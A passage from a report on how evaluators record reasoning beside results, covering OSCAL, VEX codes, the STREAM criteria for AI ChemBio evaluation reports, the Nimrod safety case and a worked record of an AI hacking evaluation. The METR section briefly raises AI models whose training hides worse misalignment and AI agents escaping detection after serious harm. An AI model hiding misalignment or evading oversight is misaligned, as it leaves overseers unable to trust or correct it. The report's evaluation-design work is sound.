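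Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These rules address the payment-card problem, where scanners depend on the shops' fees, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything that is not public. METR has publicly called the company's evidence inadequate and suggested that its models had crossed a warning threshold, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But outsiders cannot know whether METR would be as blunt about a finding that might lead Anthropic to withdraw its access. The SEC did not face that risk with Interface or Fulton Financial, because neither company could have ended the investigation by withdrawing its cooperation.

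## How to record judgement along with results

A reviewer can test the reasoning behind a conclusion only if somebody has written it down. Several formats already provide a place for reasons, ranging from a single code to a long structured argument. Software can check less of a format that gives reasons more room.

### Separating what an assessor saw from what it means

OSCAL, the NIST format that few cloud companies have adopted, has a detailed model for assessment results. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes separate entries for observations, risks and findings. A simplified version for the office laptops might look like this:

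| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | On 3 March, 18 of the 388 laptops that responded allowed passwords shorter than 12 characters. Twelve laptops did not respond. |
| Risk | An attacker could guess a short password and read the files on the laptop. The assessor lowered this risk from "moderate" to "low" for ten of the 18, whose users sign in with smart cards. |
| Finding | The office does not satisfy its password rule. The entry links to the observation and the risk. |

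This separation lets people dispute one part without changing the others. If the smart cards turn out to be optional, the assessor has to revise the risk but not the observation.

The format also has places to record false positives, risks the owner has to accept to keep the system running, and the date the results expire. Every set of results must link to an assessment plan, so a reader can compare what the assessor examined with what the assessor planned to examine.

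An assessor can still use these places badly. Lula's *Assessment Results* describes a tool that runs automated tests, stores the results as observations and uses them to mark each finding "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". This works well for checking password lengths, but when a control calls for judgement, the finding would look the same whether or not anyone had thought about the control.

Users have also found OSCAL too complex and short of tools, though technically viable, according to feedback in the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026). They wanted flexibility but complained that it creates ambiguity. If two assessors can put the same reason in different fields, their records will be hard to compare automatically.

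### A coded reason for "not affected"

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) leaves much less room for reasons. Scanners often flag a program because it contains a component with a known flaw, even if the program never runs the flawed code. In a VEX document, the supplier or another party can state that a particular product version is "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation".

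CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) gives an example about Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging software. With a matching code added, the entry would contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | ABC, version 4.2, from Example Company |
| Flaw | CVE-2021-44228 |
| Status | Not affected |
| Justification code | Vulnerable code not present |
| Impact statement | Example Company removed the class with the vulnerable code before shipping the product |

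Under this guidance, a supplier that chooses "not affected" must explain why in an impact statement. The code is optional. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines five codes, and different changes to the product would make each of them untrue:

| Code | CISA's example | A change that could make it untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | A product contains no Java code, so it cannot contain Log4j | An update adds the component |
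| Vulnerable code not present | The compiler left out the flawed function | The supplier compiles the product differently |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | A program uses the OpenSSL library only for random numbers, so it never runs the part with the Heartbleed flaw | A new feature uses that part |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The supplier closed the network ports an attacker would need, and customers cannot open them | A new version lets customers open the ports |
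| Inline mitigations already exist | The port is open, but a built-in firewall that customers cannot change blocks access | The supplier changes the firewall rules |

Customers can tell from the code when to ask again, which they can't from a bare "not affected". The code is still the supplier's assertion, and CISA says customers may reject it. The codes also don't cover attacks that combine several flaws.

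### How well the justifications work

Working out the right reason takes time, even for experts. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 cases, from 35 open-source projects, in which a component had a known flaw. In 53 of them (71 per cent), the flaw did not affect the project, usually because the project could never reach the flawed code. The researchers chose cases in which developers had changed their list of components, so the percentage may not hold for scanner warnings in general.

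Five people with experience in software engineering and security labelled the cases. They first labelled the same 15 cases independently and reached an agreement of 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they settled their differences and agreed on criteria, reviewers confirmed 88.3 per cent of the later labels without changes. Experts can therefore use such codes fairly consistently if they train together, but suppliers in different companies do not. Each case took a labeller about half an hour, so 1,000 warnings would take one person about three months.

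AI agents are much cheaper, but they are better at the status than at the reason:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct status | 89.3 per cent | 88.4 per cent |
| Correct label when the agent also had to choose the reason | 78.2 per cent | 76.4 per cent |
| Share of affected projects it recognised | 72.7 per cent | 87.9 per cent |
| Cost per case | $1.08 | $0.60 |

An agent that always answered "not affected" would get the status right in 71 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate overall than Opus 4.6, but it wrongly cleared an average of six of the 22 affected projects, compared with fewer than three for Opus. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but a customer still has good reason to want to know who or what wrote a justification, which VEX's codes do not show.

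Few suppliers publish VEX statements. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 12 participants from six US government agencies, who said adoption was low because suppliers rarely write the statements unless a customer demands them, and because sharing information about flaws can expose a company to lawsuits. CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) treats issuing a statement as a business decision for most suppliers. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) reports a search that found no real software bill of materials with VEX data embedded in the common CycloneDX format, although companies such as Cisco publish VEX documents separately.

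Customers also have reason to distrust the statements they do get. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) describes an earlier government meeting where participants pointed out that large suppliers benefit from declaring their products unaffected. One participant was interested in auditing suppliers, and several wanted more openness about statements that had proved wrong, so that customers could learn which suppliers to trust. These were small groups, so their views are informed opinion more than a measure of the market. There is little direct evidence of how often suppliers' published reasons are correct.

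Tools that generate VEX data also produce differing results. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (2025) compared seven of them on packaged software and found low consistency, mainly because they used different vulnerability databases.

The program that receives a statement can lose the reason again. DefectDojo, an open-source tool for managing security findings, copies the justification code and the impact statement into its description of each finding. But if a "not affected" statement has no code, the tool marks it "out of scope", the same status it gives a product that lacks the component. It notes the omission only in the description, where someone who filters by status will not see it. A separate "unexplained" status would make the omission visible.

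### What STREAM asks AI developers to explain

AI evaluation reports need more than five codes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Many criteria cover basic facts, such as the number of questions and how the testers graded the answers. Others ask for reasoning:

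| Subject | What the developer must report for full credit |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, scaffold, any extra training, and limits on time or tokens |
| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and how hard the testers tried to get round them |
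| Falsification | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance |
| Disagreement | Any notable dispute about the results, and how the developer dealt with it |
| Time | How long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release |
| Forecast | How performance might improve over the next three to six months, and when a later model might reach a risk threshold |

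One of the example answers shows why a threshold needs an explanation. It describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science students score 60 per cent. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60 per cent almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that a model has it. A pass mark of 60 per cent without this explanation would make the two results look equally informative.

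In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer created the test. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can satisfy every criterion by clearly describing a bad test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025. Each report covered several tests, and even the best-documented test in each left many criteria unmet:

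| Model | Criteria at least partly met for its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Together, the three reports fully met eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have overturned the conclusion.

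Some omissions changed what the results seemed to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

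All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they still found that applying it took judgement. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the differences and occasionally voted. They also invited the companies to object. The reports predate STREAM, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the standard changes what developers publish.

Some later testers record the conditions that STREAM asks for. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, states that it had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and that the biological content filter was off throughout. Readers can therefore tell that the high scores are for the model without that filter.

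### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long recorded judgement in safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The author starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For example, the claim that a fire on an aircraft is unlikely to be fatal might rest on the claims that fuel cannot reach hot pipes and that the crew can put out any fire that starts.

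On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The fire was in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the aircraft's safety case had not prevented the accident.

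The Nimrod safety case took almost four years to write, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The main criticism, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was that those involved assumed an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", so the work became essentially "a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

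Haddon-Cave (2017) adds, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the whole safety case to the manufacturer. Nobody at the base that operated the aircraft had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. About 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly mitigated when the ministry's team signed off the work during a PowerPoint presentation.

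A machine-readable record might have helped with that last failure, because software can easily count open risks and block a sign-off. It would not have caught a risk that somebody had wrongly marked as closed. Dividing an argument into neat boxes can also make it look stronger than it is. Haddon-Cave also warned about diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a log where the position is less clear.

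Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard complaints similar to those about the Nimrod. Rail companies had relied on consultants to write their safety cases, and auditors had followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless defended safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them properly. The *Nimrod Review* recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system was safe. It also recommended that the military keep them short and write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's decision to accept 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

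This defence is plausible because many of the failures came from who wrote the document and why. But an inquiry into one accident cannot show how many accidents other safety cases prevented or whether risk cases work better.

AI developers have begun to make similar arguments. McCaslin and colleagues say safety cases are an excellent way to connect evidence with conclusions but are far more detailed than an ordinary model report needs to be. Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, since they argue for an overall level of risk and METR then reviews the argument.

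METR's advice in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* resembles a risk case. METR tells assessors to analyse whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, and whether a company's AI agents could get away with serious harm. Both questions make assessors consider how a reassuring conclusion could be wrong. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case assumed the aircraft was safe and had no such prompt.

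### A worked record

The invented developer introduced at the start can now record its hacking evaluation properly. It has repaired the faulty tool and rerun the 50 exercises. It has also built ten practice networks that resemble a small company's, and breaking into each one takes five steps. It wants to release the model if the model cannot break into these networks on its own.

| Field | Entry | What software can verify | What needs a reader |
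|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Working alone, the model cannot reliably break into a small company's network | Only that the field has text | Whether the tests support the claim |
| Rule-out condition | Registered on 1 October 2026: the claim fails if the model breaks into any of the ten networks | The date, and that nobody has changed the text | Whether ten networks are enough |
| Conditions | Model 2.1, scaffold 4, safeguards off; ten attempts per task at each of two limits, 2.5 million and 50 million tokens | That versions and limits match the logs | Whether a determined attacker could get more out of the model |
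| Results, exercises | Solved 14 of 50 at the lower limit and 21 of 50 at the higher (42 per cent; 95 per cent interval 29 to 56) | The totals and the interval | Whether the exercises resemble real attacks |
| Results, networks | Broke into 0 of 10 at either limit (95 per cent upper limit: 26 per cent) | The totals and the limit | Whether the ten networks are typical |
| Not tested | Networks with active defenders; a skilled person working with the model; more than 50 million tokens; retrained versions | Only that the field has text | What else is missing |
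| What would change the conclusion | Any confirmed break-in with this model, or more than 30 exercises solved in a rerun | Whether a linked rerun has passed 30 | Whether 30 is the right number |
| Dissent | One of four evaluators considers 50 million tokens too few, because the exercise score was still rising. The other three disagree, because no attempt on a network got past the second step. | How far each attempt got, if the logs mark the steps | Who has the better argument |
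| Responsible person | Ruth Hallam, head of security testing, signed on 20 November 2026 | The signature | Whether Hallam had the time and authority to object |
| Expiry | 20 May 2027, or as soon as the model, tools or scaffold change | The date and the version numbers | Whether a small change matters |
| Logs | Links to 1,200 transcripts. Network designs withheld; a government institute has examined them. | That all 1,200 exist and nobody has altered them | Whether the model cheated or a tool failed |

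The upper limit for the networks depends on the developer's judgement about what to count. Counting failures on ten networks gives 26 per cent. Counting the 100 attempts at the higher token limit would have given 3 per cent, which would be misleading because repeated attempts on one network are not independent. Software can recalculate either figure, but a reader has to notice which one the developer chose.

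A reader who saw only "0 of 10" might approve the release. The full record gives an official reasons to hesitate. Zero successes on ten networks doesn't rule out a success rate of one in four, the exercise score rose with the token limit, and one evaluator objected for that reason. The official could ask for tests with a higher token limit and more networks before deciding.

### Ways the design could fail

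The most obvious danger is that developers might fill the records with empty phrases. Hamer and colleagues note that software suppliers at earlier meetings had called bills of materials "mere checkmarks", which companies completed to the minimum standard. A developer could likewise paste "no notable disagreements" into every safety record. STREAM asks a developer with no disagreements to explain how it would have handled one, but the explanation may become another standard paragraph.

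The rule-out condition is harder to fake because the developer has to write it before seeing the results, which can contradict it. Software could also flag text that recurs across records. To check the dissent field, a reviewer would have to ask the evaluators privately whether it matches what they said, which is feasible only for a random sample. The software should count an empty required field against the claim. iPost did this with missed scans, though only weakly.

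Recording judgement makes work for readers as well as writers. McCaslin and colleagues believe that developers can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, and that a template might save time, but they did not measure this. Reading 1,200 transcripts takes far longer than writing the record. It would make sense to follow Haddon-Cave's advice to keep the effort proportionate. The full record, including a named dissenter, would be required only when a company relies on a result to justify a release or to rule out a serious danger, and not for a routine score on a public leaderboard.

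Some details are too dangerous or too valuable to publish. STREAM lets a developer withhold them if the developer shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then states publicly what it has confirmed. The record therefore needs a "withheld" value that differs from a blank. Participants in the 2025 government meeting wanted the same for bills of materials, so that suppliers could declare "known unknowns".

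Recording dissent also creates a legal risk. An employee's written warning could be costly in court if the model later causes harm, and fear of lawsuits already discourages VEX statements. A company might therefore leave objections out of the record. It could instead publish only that somebody disagreed and show the objection itself to an outside reviewer. This would protect the company better than publishing the full text, but the public would have to rely on the reviewer.

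Pressure for a single grade will be hard to resist. STREAM gives each criterion one point, half a point or none, and anyone can add these up, although McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes an automated system that scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total, with a quarter of the marks for safety evaluation. A format's designers can decline to issue grades, as Evaluation Cards does, but at that price they cannot stop others from issuing them.

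Schema designers can make a grade harder to separate from its reasons. The schema could omit any overall pass or fail, and software that requests a score could also receive the claim, the expiry date and any dissent. A buyer who needs a yes or no would then have to write a rule, such as rejecting any record that has expired or whose logs no outsider has seen. Other people could at least inspect and criticise that rule.

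### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep individual answers and transcripts | They exposed Pythia's false score of zero, and Anthropic found a fourth security incident while preparing transcripts for METR | Good evidence that they reveal errors |
| Put a short explanation beside each result | FedRAMP found that this made its pilot reviews faster | Some evidence, from the programme's own account |
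| Use coded reasons, as in VEX | Trained experts can apply them fairly consistently, but few suppliers publish them | Workable, with little evidence that suppliers' reasons are reliable |
| Ask specific questions about test conditions, as in STREAM | Scoring three reports exposed omissions that changed the meaning of results | Evidence that it finds gaps, none yet that it improves reports |
| Involve the people who operate the system | The Nimrod and Ladbroke Grove inquiries criticised safety cases written without them | Evidence from accidents, without a comparison group |
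| Let an outside body confirm withheld details | METR has published conclusions while stating what Anthropic redacted | In use, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Register rule-out conditions in advance | Medicine and the social sciences use preregistration widely | A proposal for AI safety records |
| Record dissent, a responsible person and expiry triggers | STREAM asks for dissent and OSCAL has a place for expiry | Proposals, without a test of whether they improve decisions |

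Researchers could test the proposals fairly cheaply by copying the design of the web shop study. They could plant errors in a real evaluation, such as a broken tool or a misleading sample size, then give one group of reviewers only the score and another the full record. If the second group found no more of the errors than the first, the extra fields would not be worth the effort.
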